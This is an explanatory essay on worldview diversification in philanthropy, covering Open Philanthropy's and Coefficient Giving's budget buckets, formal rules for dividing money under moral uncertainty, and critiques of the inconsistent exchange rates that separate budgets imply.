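Karnofsky also departs from ordinary expected value by doubting that the good done under different worldviews is comparable at all. This doubt matters in practice because the choice of unit can reverse which option looks better. Suppose a dollar yields 100 hen years if spent on hens or 0.01 human years if spent on nets, and a funder gives equal credence to two moral views, one on which a year of human life is worth 10 years of hen life and one on which it is worth a million. Measured in human years, a hen year is worth 0.1 or almost nothing, for an average of 0.05. A dollar spent on hens is then worth 5 human years, 500 times as much as a dollar spent on nets. Measured in hen years, a human year is worth 10 or a million, for an average of about 500,000, and a dollar spent on nets is worth 50 times as much as a dollar spent on hens.

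The two calculations use the same prices and credences but different units. To get a single answer, the funder must decide how to convert between the units of the two moral views, and neither view determines how. Philosophers have proposed methods for this, but Karnofsky was very unsure how useful they were.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since relied more openly on this doubt. In its newer explainer of Karnofsky's idea, it says that moral frameworks can disagree about what kind of thing matters at all. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It calls it controversial to deny that there is a single scale, and does not claim that this view is obviously correct. It also accepts that it will fail to maximize impact by any one standard.

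The lack of a common scale is a good reason to distrust a calculation that favors spending the whole budget on hens, but it is not by itself a reason to split the budget. If saving children and freeing hens are incomparable, spending everything on either one is no worse than dividing the money. To justify diversification, a funder needs a further principle, such as fairness between the worldviews. Any split also implies an exchange rate between hens and children, and Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that the implied rates are inconsistent.

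This doubt is weak when people disagree only about facts. Estimates of 20% and 0.1% for the chance of an AI catastrophe are on the same scale, and so are estimates of the lives lost. Units become a problem when the funder must also decide how much to count the lives of people who may never be born, or whether to trust speculative estimates at all.

### Staff, lessons and reputation

Karnofsky also lists practical benefits that hold even if a funder rejects the philosophy. The main one is option value, the ability to change course later. He thought it very possible that in ten years another worldview would look much stronger than his current best guess. Saving money also keeps some options open, but a funder cannot quickly build a team that knows a field and has earned the trust to make grants in it.

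This argument supports only a small presence in each of many causes. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three others who knew enough to give informed feedback, but he thought returns diminished rapidly beyond that. A funder could therefore keep most of its options open and still spend most of its money on one worldview.

Working on several causes also helps a funder learn. Efforts to prevent global catastrophes offer little feedback, while criminal justice reform, which Open Philanthropy also funded, shows results sooner. Karnofsky hoped that spreading money over ten very different long shots would produce at least one success, and that no successes would be a sign that something was wrong. That sign would be weak, because if each cause has a 10% chance of success and the chances are independent, a funder that judged all ten correctly would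 still see no success 35% of the time. Karnofsky acknowledged that ten is a small number of bets and that they all rely on the same people's reasoning.

Funding familiar causes also made Open Philanthropy's values easier to recognize for journalists and other casual observers, who sometimes questioned the motives behind its stranger ones. A varied portfolio makes a funder useful to donors who share its general aims but have a different best guess. It also keeps the work interesting for staff, though Karnofsky said that morale alone would not justify the policy.

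### Who should not diversify

Diminishing returns explain why Karnofsky did not recommend the policy to small donors. If a cause already receives $30 million a year, a donor who adds $100,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by about a quarter of 1% on his curve. The donor's favourite cause is still their favourite after the gift, so they have no reason to send part of the money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). With that much money, it can easily use up the best opportunities in a small field, unless the field grows as fast as the budget.

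He also excluded anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. The expected-value argument supports this, since a large enough lead leaves the other causes almost nothing. But the exemption is risky because confidence is a poor guide to who is right, and the funder who most needs a hedge may be the one who sees no need for it. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the bargain behind the veil, where people are already sure of their values and agree to share anyway. If fairness requires a rich funder to honour such an agreement, it requires this even of a funder who is certain about one cause.

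## How to set each worldview's share

A funder that divides its money among worldviews still has to choose the proportions. In January 2018, Karnofsky described a tentative way to choose them in *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy*. He expected that working out the details could take many years.

### The buckets

In the update, Karnofsky describes a default approach in which a funder measures every grant on one scale, such as lives improved per dollar, and pays for whatever scores best. Under the diversifying approach, the funder divides its money into buckets, one for each worldview, and judges grants from each bucket by that worldview's own standard. A grant then competes only with other uses of the same bucket.

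Two disagreements define the main buckets, one about animals and one about the future. On an animal-inclusive view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could cheaply help have at least 1% of the moral weight of a human, while on a human-centric view they have effectively none. Long-termists judge grants by how much they improve civilization's long-run prospects, while near-termists might count only benefits that people could observe within about 50 years. Of the four possible combinations, Karnofsky merged the two long-termist ones because he expected them to fund nearly the same work, which left three worldviews: long-termist, near-termist animal-inclusive, and near-termist human-centric. He had also considered treating something like sequence thinking and cluster thinking as rival worldviews, but left them out for the time being.

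Other buckets served practical purposes. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work, partly to help Open Philanthropy attract good advisers and staff. He also wanted to reserve about 10% of all giving for "straightforward charity", which helps people in need without relying on exotic or speculative claims. He thought this would be a credible sign of good motives. The other board members generally did not share that reasoning, but Karnofsky thought they would worry more about deceiving themselves if Open Philanthropy did no such giving.

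### What the donor with two advisers would do

Karnofsky called an equal split between worldviews "blunt and unprincipled" and used it only as a starting point. He proposed adjusting it based on several considerations, which lead to very different splits for the donor with $100 million and two advisers.

The donor could divide the money in proportion to their credence in each worldview, which is the probability that they would endorse it after long and careful reflection. The donor trusts both advisers equally, so AI safety and health would get $50 million each.

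Karnofsky also wanted to give more to worldviews with more "total value at stake". Suppose a funder has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another, but the less likely one would offer opportunities 1,000 times as good if it were correct. That worldview would get 20% of the money if the funder divided it by credence alone, and 99.6% if the funder multiplied credence by stakes. Karnofsky expected to end up in between. For the donor, the best use of $100 million saves an expected 160,000 lives if the alarmed adviser is right and 20,000 if the sceptic is right. If the donor divides the money in proportion to credence times stakes, AI safety gets $89 million.

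Fairness agreements resemble the bargain behind the veil, except that the people making them do not yet know which causes will turn out to be promising. In Karnofsky's example, the two sides agree that the long-termist bucket will grow if the risk of civilization collapsing for good within 100 years turns out to be above one level, and shrink if it is below another. Suppose the advisers had agreed to start from an even split, raise AI safety's share to three-quarters if the risk was above 5%, and cut it to a quarter if the risk was below 0.5%. The alarmed adviser would now claim $75 million for AI safety, and the sceptic would allow it $25 million. The average of their estimates would give AI safety $75 million, while the geometric mean, 1.4%, would leave it with $50 million. The agreement works only if both sides accept some measurement of the risk, and the advisers have no measurement they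 both accept.

The update also describes an "outlier opportunities" principle. A funder who can do an unusually large amount of good by one worldview's standard, while giving up only an ordinary amount by another's, should usually do so. Karnofsky imagines a funder who rates campaigns for hens 2,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, then finds a $1 million treatment for a rare disease that is 1,000 times as cost-effective as those charities. The hen campaigns are still more than twice as cost-effective as the treatment, but Karnofsky finds a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment.

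This principle hardly affects the donor, because AI safety is only four times as good as the health programme on the average estimate. A health grant five times as good as usual would win without the principle. If the donor also counted future generations, and so valued AI safety 100 times as highly, the principle could get a $1 million health grant funded if it was 100 times as good as usual, and AI safety would still get the other $99 million.

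AI safety's share therefore ranges from $25 million to $99 million, depending on which consideration the donor emphasises. The update also allows for not dividing the money at all. Karnofsky asked how far worldviews are like people with different goals, who can bargain, and how far they are just different beliefs about facts, which a funder can average. He favoured the default approach for uncertainty about whether animals are conscious, which he treated as a factual question. The two advisers also disagree about a fact, and a donor who averaged their estimates would give all the money to AI safety.

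Karnofsky expected to recommend more than half of Open Philanthropy's money for long-termist causes, though he was still sceptical of the ethical view that most favours them, which places great importance on large numbers of happy people coming to exist. His reasons were that the stakes were enormous if that view was right, the opportunities looked unusually good for this moment in history, and other philanthropists were neglecting them.

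Open Philanthropy used the 10% share for straightforward charity to set a budget. Half of the share would be spent at a rate of 5% of Open Philanthropy's total giving each year, and GiveWell chose how fast to spend the other half. After subtracting money already allocated to GiveWell's costs and to its grants for developing new charities, Open Philanthropy arrived at $75 million for the top charities in 2017. Most of the other shares were undecided. Staff were to write down their credences and preferred allocations and discuss the differences, and the funders behind Good Ventures would make the final decision.

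### Formal rules for dividing the money

Philosophers have looked for rules that depend less on such judgements. Most of their work concerns moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral theory is right), so it fits the two advisers imperfectly. Applying the rules to the donor's numbers still shows how much their results differ.

The most popular rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The funder assigns a credence to each theory and a number to how strongly each theory supports each option, with all the numbers on one scale. For each option, the funder multiplies each theory's number by the credence in that theory and adds the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that this should be the standard approach to moral uncertainty because maximising expected value is the standard approach to uncertainty about facts.

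The rule rarely recommends a split. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory on which deworming is five times as good as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. On the paper's scale, giving everything to deworming scores 340, while a 60–40 split scores 308. The rule also requires the common scale that Karnofsky doubted. It can lead to fanaticism too, since someone with a tiny credence in a religion might have to fund its missionaries instead of malaria nets, because saving a soul from eternal damnation would be worth so much more than saving a life.

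Variance normalisation is meant to solve the problem of scale. The funder rescales each theory's numbers so that they are equally spread out across the available options, then maximises the expected total. This requires credences, each theory's own numbers and a list of options. The list is the method's weak point. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give an example with four grant applications and two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

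| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences, the funder chooses to eradicate the disease if nobody has proposed the rat experiments, but cash transfers if somebody has, even though neither theory ranks the experiments first. The −50 widens the spread of the first column so much that rescaling leaves almost no difference there between the other three applications. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the funder can avoid this by measuring the spread only among options that no alternative beats on one theory without doing worse on the other.

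*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a parliament whose delegates represent moral theories in proportion to the donor's credences. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so even a small party has something to bargain with. Applied literally, this would have the donor toss a coin to decide where the whole $100 million goes. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that Newberry and Ord themselves dislike the idea that what a person should do could depend on a random draw.

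The result also depends on the procedure the parliament uses to decide. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users assign delegates to worldviews and pick a procedure for dividing money among charitable projects. In one application, about the trade-off between saving lives and raising incomes, delegates who place enormous value on life have very little influence if the procedure follows the median view, but could have much more if it uses approval voting or maximises expected choiceworthiness. Rethink Priorities concedes that it can be hard to tell which procedure is appropriate.

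Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as bargainers and use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. It requires the credences, each theory's numbers and a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the bargaining failed. The funder picks the option that maximises

(gain for theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain for theory 2)^(credence in theory 2) × …

where each gain is the improvement over the disagreement point. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten leaves the choice unchanged, so claiming larger stakes wins nothing, as in the bargain behind the veil. But the bargaining is imaginary, so no fact settles what would happen if it failed. The disagreement point could be the worst outcome for each theory, for example, or the result of doing nothing.

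Another difficulty is that the answer depends on which decisions the funder considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian theory that gives most weight to extinction and a common-sense theory that gives most weight to not killing. If she takes the choices one at a time, the rule has her toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, it has her let the two die and put the money toward reducing the risk of extinction, which satisfies each theory on the choice it weights most. A funder that sets its budgets one at a time could miss a good combination of budgets in the same way.

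In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. By 2024 they considered bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) starts from the intuition that someone with 60% credence in a theory favouring global health, and 40% in one favouring future generations, may reasonably split their donations 60–40. No existing theory supported this, so Lloyd proposed treating each moral theory as the owner of a share of the money equal to the funder's credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into a "moral marketplace", where the owners can also make deals that benefit both sides. The inputs are the funder's credences and each theory's preferences.

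This rule ignores stakes unless a deal takes them into account. It also works badly for decisions that can't be divided. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. Under one version of the rule, they should push him with 10% probability. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so the three also offer a version that always picks the option with the higher probability.

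The table applies all these rules to the donor, assuming that returns do not diminish.

| Rule | AI safety's share if the donor trusts both advisers equally | AI safety's share if the donor gives the sceptic 60% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | $100 million | $100 million |
| Variance normalisation | Every split is equally good | Nothing |
| Moral parliament, taken literally | 50% chance of $100 million | 40% chance of $100 million |
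| Nash bargaining, starting from each side's worst outcome | $50 million | $40 million |
| Nash bargaining, starting from doing nothing | $45 million | $33 million |
| Budgets as property | $50 million | $40 million |

If a donor has 60% credence in the sceptic's worldview, AI safety can get the whole budget or none of it, depending on the rule for turning credences into shares. The donor has to choose that rule first, and people who know which cause a rule favours may find it hard to choose impartially.

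Kaczmarek and colleagues write that Moskovitz and Tuna have promised to give away billions, apparently in line with proportional division. Proportional division only partly describes the 2018 update, in which credence is one of several considerations.

### How grouping changes the shares

Before applying any of these rules, a funder must decide what counts as one worldview. If Open Philanthropy had divided its money equally among the four combinations of views on animals and the future, the two long-termist worldviews would have received half. After Karnofsky merged those two, an equal division among the resulting three worldviews would have given long-termists a third. On a budget of $100 million, they would have lost about $17 million without any change in anyone's views.

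Dividing by credence can prevent a worldview from gaining influence by being split into variants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that under Nash bargaining, one theory with 30% credence has the same influence as two identical copies with 15% each. The same holds if each theory gets its own budget, since the two copies together get as much as the original. Following the single most credible theory has the opposite fault, because splitting a theory weakens it. A theory with 40% credence would beat three variants of another with 20% each.

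This protection works only if the funder's credences don't depend on how the list divides up the worldviews. A staff member who fills in a spreadsheet with three rows for near-termist views and one for long-termism might well give near-termism more total weight than if each had a single row.

Minimum budgets make the grouping of worldviews matter even more. Karnofsky suggested that the first money spent on a worldview might often count as an outlier opportunity, because it pays for staff who can find the best grants. Splitting one worldview into two could then justify two starting budgets. There is also no obvious place to stop dividing. People disagree about whether wellbeing consists of happiness, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods, and each answer could justify its own share of the human-centric bucket.

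### Whether the human-centric bucket has a sound basis

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports worldview diversification but thinks the bucket for near-termist, human-centric giving lacks a good foundation. It appears to assume that only humans and the near future matter, and he does not find it especially uncertain whether either assumption is true. Near-termism also doesn't reliably favour global health, since it might require putting vast numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people. He suspects that people really support global health charities because these stay close to common sense and have dependable long-run benefits.

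Chappell proposes three different buckets. The first would fund work to reduce suffering as such, which would mostly help animals. The second would fund "reliable global capacity growth", which means strengthening people's ability to solve problems and improve the world, and would cover most work on global health. The third would fund high-impact long shots, such as attempts to prevent human extinction. A funder would set the shares by judging how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and how the total value of improving human lives, including knock-on effects, compares with the value of reducing suffering.

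Some work would have to move to a different worldview's share. Care for the elderly, for example, may do little for humanity's future capacity, so it would have to compete with animal welfare on how much suffering it relieves.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this in the 2018 update. He based the human-centric view on special obligations to humans, or on distrust of explicit estimates of how much animals matter. He did not rely on the claim that animals lack consciousness, which he thought nobody could be confident about. The distrust of explicit estimates is close to Chappell's first question, and both resemble the choice between sequence thinking and cluster thinking that Karnofsky had considered using to define worldviews. Chappell adds what someone with this distrust should aim for instead.

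Chappell described his proposal as radical in theory but conservative in practice. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that it would change practice a great deal. He argued that a funder seeking to increase global capacity would choose whom to help by how much they were likely to contribute later, and so might stop helping people in extreme poverty. It would try to raise birth rates if it wanted a larger population, and otherwise would focus less on preventing infant deaths. It would also spend more on education. Shah expected most supporters of global health to dislike the first two changes in particular.

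Chappell replied that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that the lower cost probably outweighs any difference in what people go on to contribute. He also considered preventing infant deaths an extremely cheap way to increase human capacity, and welcomed more support for education. His reply answers part of the objection, but it makes the case for global health depend on facts about costs and long-run effects. For example, a poor society might gain more capacity from fewer children who are better fed and taught. Chappell doubted this, but accepted that, if true, it would be a reason to move money.

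### Buckets and the status quo

Chappell was looking for principles that would justify substantial support for familiar global health charities. Working backwards like this makes some sense. If people are more confident that saving poor children is worthwhile than in any theory of why, that confidence is some evidence that a good reason exists. But a funder could use the same method to defend any programme that has lasted long enough to seem obviously worthwhile. A bucket has an independent basis only if its principle could lead the funder to drop the programmes inside it. Chappell's bucket for capacity growth meets this condition, which is why Shah did not find it conservative.

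The 2018 buckets matched work that Open Philanthropy was already doing, and Karnofsky acknowledged that inertia played a role. He expected to choose some policy and science causes partly because of past decisions and the preferences of specialist staff. He also planned to make big budget changes gradually, especially cuts, because stable budgets help staff to plan and abrupt changes would waste the expertise they had built up.

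Karnofsky expected most changes in the shares to come from growth, because it is easier to expand a programme than to shrink one. This protects a programme's budget in dollars but not its share. If total giving doubles and all the new money goes elsewhere, an old programme's share falls by half. His main recommendation also favoured causes that most philanthropists neglected, so the buckets did not simply preserve conventional choices.

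The division itself could still persist, because each bucket's staff judge grants by that bucket's own standard and have little reason to ask whether the bucket should exist. Open Philanthropy made developing "worldview investigations" a priority for 2019. These would examine the debatable views behind its choice of causes and invite outsiders to challenge them. Such investigations offer some protection against inertia, provided their findings can change the buckets as well as the grants.

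### How Coefficient Giving describes its practice in 2026

In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alex Berger, writes that the organization has historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". This means the next dollar should do about as much good in one area as in another. This is easiest for causes that share a worldview, such as malaria prevention and economic growth in poor countries. Equalising returns between hen welfare and preventing human extinction requires a common scale, which the 2018 update avoided by giving each bucket its own benchmark.

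Berger wants the organization to pay less attention to marginal trade-offs because nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026. Many of its best grants were far more cost-effective than its last dollar of spending, but they became possible only after staff recruited a founder or helped create a new organization. Staff who concentrate on comparing the next available grants may never do that work. He still values the marginal approach because it keeps a funder open to grantees' good ideas even when they do not fit its own strategy.

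Funding has grown, but Berger writes that it still falls well short of the opportunities and that the organization still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Good Ventures is also no longer the only significant source of money. Other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, and those who give to a particular fund help to set the shares through that choice.

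## Whether separate budgets are inconsistent

A funder with separate budgets for children and hens never has to state how many hens it would leave in cages to save a child, but its grants imply an answer because the money in one budget could have gone to the other. Sempere argues that under fixed yearly budgets, this implied exchange rate shifts as opportunities change. The funder then gets less of both goods than the same money could have bought.

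### The rate that fixed budgets imply

Sempere considers a deliberately simple policy, in which a funder gives each of two causes the same sum every year. The good done by one cause is measured in greens, and the good done by the other in reds. A green might be a year of healthy human life, and a red some amount of relief for farm animals. The staff for each cause fund the best grants first and stop when their budget runs out.

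Suppose the last green grant the funder made produced 10 greens, and the same money would have produced 2 reds through the best red grant it turned down. By not moving the money to the red grant, the funder acted as if 10 greens were better than 2 reds, so a green must be worth more than 0.2 reds. Suppose also that the last red grant produced 3 reds, and the same money would have produced 5 greens. A green must then be worth less than 0.6 reds. Any exchange rate between 0.2 and 0.6 reds per green fits that year's grants.

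The next year, green opportunities are worse and red ones are better, but the budgets stay the same. The green staff now fund grants they would have rejected a year earlier, while the red staff run out of money before reaching grants they would have accepted then. If the last green grant produces only 4 greens and the same money would have produced 8 reds, the funder is acting as if a green were worth more than 2 reds, and no single exchange rate between greens and reds fits its grants in both years.

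### More of both goods for the same money

This inconsistency can leave a funder with less of every good it values. Suppose that in year one a marginal $1 million buys 10 units of good A or 2 of good B, and that in year two it buys 4 of A or 8 of B. The funder could gain 6 units of each by moving $1 million from B's budget to A's in year one and moving it back in year two.

| Change | Good A | Good B |
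|---|---|---|
| Year one: $1 million from B to A | +10 | −2 |
| Year two: $1 million from A to B | −4 | +8 |
| Total | +6 | +6 |

The funder spends the same amount each year, and each cause gets the same amount over the two years, but the funder ends up with six more units of each good. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that is better by at least one standard and worse by none. The funder doesn't need to know how A compares with B, because more of both is better at any exchange rate.

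The example assumes that the funder knows in year one what its money will buy in year two. If $1 million turned out to buy only 1 unit of B in year two, lending the money would leave B's side one unit worse off. The funder must also be able to move money between causes and years without disrupting the organizations that depend on it. Finally, a unit of B must be worth as much in year two as in year one, which is doubtful if B is work against a danger that might arrive in the meantime.

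### What an efficient division looks like

The example illustrates a more general result, which *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) explains using Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once moving money can't save any more lives, his choices fit some price per life, such as $500,000. He buys whatever saves lives for less than that and rejects whatever costs more per life.

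The same reasoning applies if Robert values some lives more than others. He may save two children instead of eight old people, which is consistent with valuing a child as much as five old people. But if he makes two other choices that each save two old people instead of one child, he has saved four fewer old people overall and no more children.

Economists have a more precise version. For each possible way of dividing the money, record the total amounts of A and B that it produces. A division is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other division produces more of one good without producing less of the other. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, start from the standard result that every efficient division maximises a weighted sum,

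(weight on A) × (amount of A) + (weight on B) × (amount of B)

for some pair of weights, neither of them negative and at least one of them positive. The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate. The result requires the set of possible outcomes to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. Money that can be divided finely and has diminishing returns usually produces such a set. On a graph of A against B, the boundary then bulges outward, and a straight line can touch it at any efficient point without crossing it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

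The converse can fail if B has a weight of zero, because several divisions may tie for the most A while producing different amounts of B, and all but one of them waste some B. Requiring every weight to be positive rules this out but misses some efficient divisions at the edges. Che and colleagues therefore characterise efficiency exactly by maximising in rounds. Later rounds break the ties left by earlier ones, and every weight is positive in the last round.

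Grants that can't be split can also make efficient choices look inconsistent. With $4 million left, Robert might spend it to save 8 lives because he can't afford a $5 million option that saves 15. A funder that makes a few very large grants may therefore appear to change its exchange rate even when it isn't wasting money.

This doesn't determine what the rate should be. Spending everything on hens can be efficient, and so can spending everything on children or many of the divisions in between. Each fits different weights, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Robert also doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000 and is offered nothing in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. A funder can be efficient without estimating a rate, as long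 as its choices fit one.

### Saving and borrowing

One way to achieve this is to let each bucket move its own money between years. In the two-year example, A's bucket could spend $1 million of its year-two money early, gaining 10 units and losing 4. B's bucket could save $1 million for year two, losing 2 units and gaining 8. Each gains a net 6 units, as in the swap, but without a trade between them.

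If each bucket moves money between years until its next dollar would do as much good in one year as in the other, a dollar buys the same amount of A in both years and the same amount of B in both years, so the implied exchange rate between them stays the same. Investment returns don't change this, because they make waiting equally attractive to both buckets. The inconsistency in the example therefore comes from fixing the yearly sums, which separate budgets don't require.

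Open Philanthropy's 2018 update gave buckets some of this freedom. Each bucket was to have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. Sempere quotes this passage as a sign of the inconsistency in the funder's approach, since the standards were separate. But a bucket that can save is already better off than one that must spend a fixed sum every year.

According to the update, stable yearly budgets help staff plan and spare them from comparing every grant with the alternatives in every other cause. Those comparisons are hard because one specialist knows the grant and others know the alternatives. The steady yearly share for straightforward charity was also meant to show a continuing commitment, which past gifts could not show. To get these benefits, a funder has to give up some of the gains from waiting for better opportunities.

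### Trades between buckets

Saving works when a bucket's staff can see a change coming, but trades can also help with changes that nobody can predict. Suppose a coin toss decides whether next year will be like year one or year two in the example. Before the toss, the two buckets could agree to move $1 million to A in the first case and to B in the second. Each would expect to gain three units, even though one of them will lose after the toss.

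*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay about when a group of agents behaves like a single one, discusses this kind of agreement. Its author had earlier argued that a market of traders with different goals could avoid being exploited without acting as if it had a single goal. A critic replied that the traders would sign contracts with one another that made the whole market act like one agent with consistent preferences. Similarly, if the worldviews in a foundation could make every useful contract in advance, they would behave as if they had agreed on an exchange rate.

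Open Philanthropy was already open to such deals in 2018, when it proposed fairness agreements. Sempere accepts that trading could remove the inconsistency, but objects that the resulting rates would be "dangling". They would depend on arbitrary facts such as how stubborn each side was or how well it negotiated.

In the two-year example, suppose B's bucket lends A's bucket $1 million in year one, and the two sides negotiate the repayment. If returns stay constant, any repayment between $250,000 and $2.5 million leaves neither side worse off.

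| Repaid in year two | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 9 | 0 |
| $1 million | 6 | 6 |
| $2.5 million | 0 | 18 |

Every row is at least as good for both sides as refusing to trade, so the Pareto argument gives no reason to prefer one row to another. A tougher negotiator for B would get more of the gain, but a foundation has no actual negotiators, so someone has to decide how hard each side bargains. Che and colleagues show that the weights behind an efficient division can be interpreted as bargaining power, which fits Sempere's complaint. The funder could use a formal bargaining rule to divide the gains, but would still have to choose the rule.

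Sempere suspects that a funder would often satisfy its own preferences better by deciding how much it values each outcome and then maximising the total. That would replace arbitrary bargaining power with a value judgement that may be just as hard to defend. It would also expose the whole budget to inflated estimates again, whereas a bad bargain still leaves each bucket with most of its money.

Trades can weaken that protection too. The people who favour a bucket usually know the most about its opportunities, so the other side has to rely on their estimates. If they become more alarmed every year, they may keep borrowing and promise to repay when things calm down. The lenders could then be financing the kind of mistake that separate budgets were supposed to contain. A loan is safer if both sides agree in advance on events that would trigger repayment, but finding suitable events takes work.

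Somebody must also enforce the deal. A foundation with one source of money can move it between budgets, but Open Philanthropy also advised other donors, who had causes of their own. Berger told readers of an online forum that treating these donors' gifts as interchangeable would do the donors a disservice. Two donors might still gain from a swap, but if they didn't make one, that would not show that either had inconsistent values.

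### Budgets for values instead of causes

The simple policy also gives each cause its own budget, whereas someone with a single worldview can care about several causes. Suppose campaigners ended the worst abuses on farms, including the caging of hens. A budget reserved for animals would then have to be spent on smaller and smaller improvements. Someone with an animal-inclusive worldview also cares about people, and could move the money to malaria nets once these did more good. This person's values determine the rate at which they trade animals against people, so that rate does not change just because good opportunities to help animals have run out.

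The 2018 buckets followed this principle, since one was animal-inclusive and none was for animals alone. Coefficient Giving's newer explainer of Karnofsky's idea lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. The second and third sound more like kinds of work than sets of values. If the staff in charge of scientific progress may spend only on science, their budget is in effect a cause budget and has the problem Sempere describes.

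Defining buckets by values makes each worldview internally consistent, but the worldviews can still be inconsistent with one another. A funder could therefore miss a trade between a human-centric bucket and an animal-inclusive one that would help both.

### Several sets of values in one person

Sempere's alternative assumes that the funder has an exchange rate to discover. But a person may hold several sets of values without a settled way to combine them. If asked how many hens are worth a child, they might weigh the answers implied by each set of values, which is close to how worldview diversification allocates money.

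Open Philanthropy's update adds that people can disagree about how to find a rate. Some people hold the human-centric view because they distrust explicit estimates. Assigning that view a probability and using it in a calculation would settle the dispute by the method they reject. The update calls this question-begging and expresses doubt that any available method would be fair to both sides.

Uncertainty about values is a good reason to refuse to name an exchange rate between A and B, but it does not excuse passing up a Pareto improvement. Someone who cannot compare A with B can still see that six more units of each is better than none. In its explainer, Coefficient Giving calls diversification "the most coherent way we've found to act under deep uncertainty". A funder who diversifies accepts that any compromise falls short of the maximum by each single standard. But uncertainty about values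 does not justify choosing a plan that does worse by every standard than another available plan.

*Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* asked Open Philanthropy exactly how much more it valued a unit of human welfare than a unit of an animal's, and how it had arrived at the figure. Oehlsen declined to give precise numbers because they were so uncertain, but calculated that if animal welfare work was 1,000 times as cost-effective, as the critic claimed, then moving a chicken to better farm conditions for 0.85 years was worth as much as a year of human life. Many people would immediately reject that exchange rate and others would defend it, but stating it at least lets them see what they disagree about.

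### The cost of finding a rate

Estimates take money and staff time, and a Pareto improvement may stop being one once the funder has paid for the research needed to find it. Sempere acknowledges this in a footnote but doubts that it matters here. He puts the cost of better estimates at under $10 million, for a foundation with a fortune in the tens of billions. That is less than 0.1% of even $10 billion, so the research would pay for itself if it made the rest of the money slightly more effective.

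However, money might not buy good estimates. Sempere considers estimation fairly advanced in global health, new in animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He notes that some of this speculative work might not reduce the risk of extinction, or might even increase it. He works for a research organization that develops such estimates, so he has both relevant experience and a stake in the answer.

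Within its human-centred work, the funder already compares very different goods. Berger wrote that it valued an extra home in an expensive American city at just over $400,000, counting effects on incomes, innovation and carbon emissions. Because it expected each dollar to do about 2,100 times as much good as its basic unit, a housing grant qualified if it produced an extra home for every $200 or so. The figures may be wrong, but staff can use them to compare housing policy with medical research. Comparing either with freeing hens would also require moral weights.

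A bucket's staff can get some of the gains without those weights, because deciding when to save only requires comparing this year's opportunities in their own field with next year's. Sempere's recommendation to invest in comparisons between causes goes further than his two-year argument requires.

### How much consistency the funder wants

Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework*, examined how Open Philanthropy weighed longer lives against higher incomes. He found it unclear which theories of wellbeing, death and population its method relied on, and argued that the method drew on conflicting theories of wellbeing. Open Philanthropy gave its own view of consistency in reply.

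Berger, then co-chief executive, answered that the organization was less worried about internal consistency than it thought philosophers should be, and less interested in demanding exercises to become more consistent unless they had obviously large practical benefits. Faced with a criticism, it mainly asked how its spending would change if the criticism were right, and how much it was losing through its current mistakes. Berger gave the example of a calculation in which roughly tripling the value placed on lives in some countries would have changed what the organization supported, but the loss from getting the value wrong was surprisingly small. He also conceded that the case for worldview diversification "remains undertheorized".

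The calculation suggested that choosing the wrong moral weight would usually lose only 2–5% of the good the funder could do, but Plant thought this could hold only for a narrow range of moral views. For instance, switching between two accounts of why death is bad could change the value of saving lives relative to improving them by a factor of five or more.

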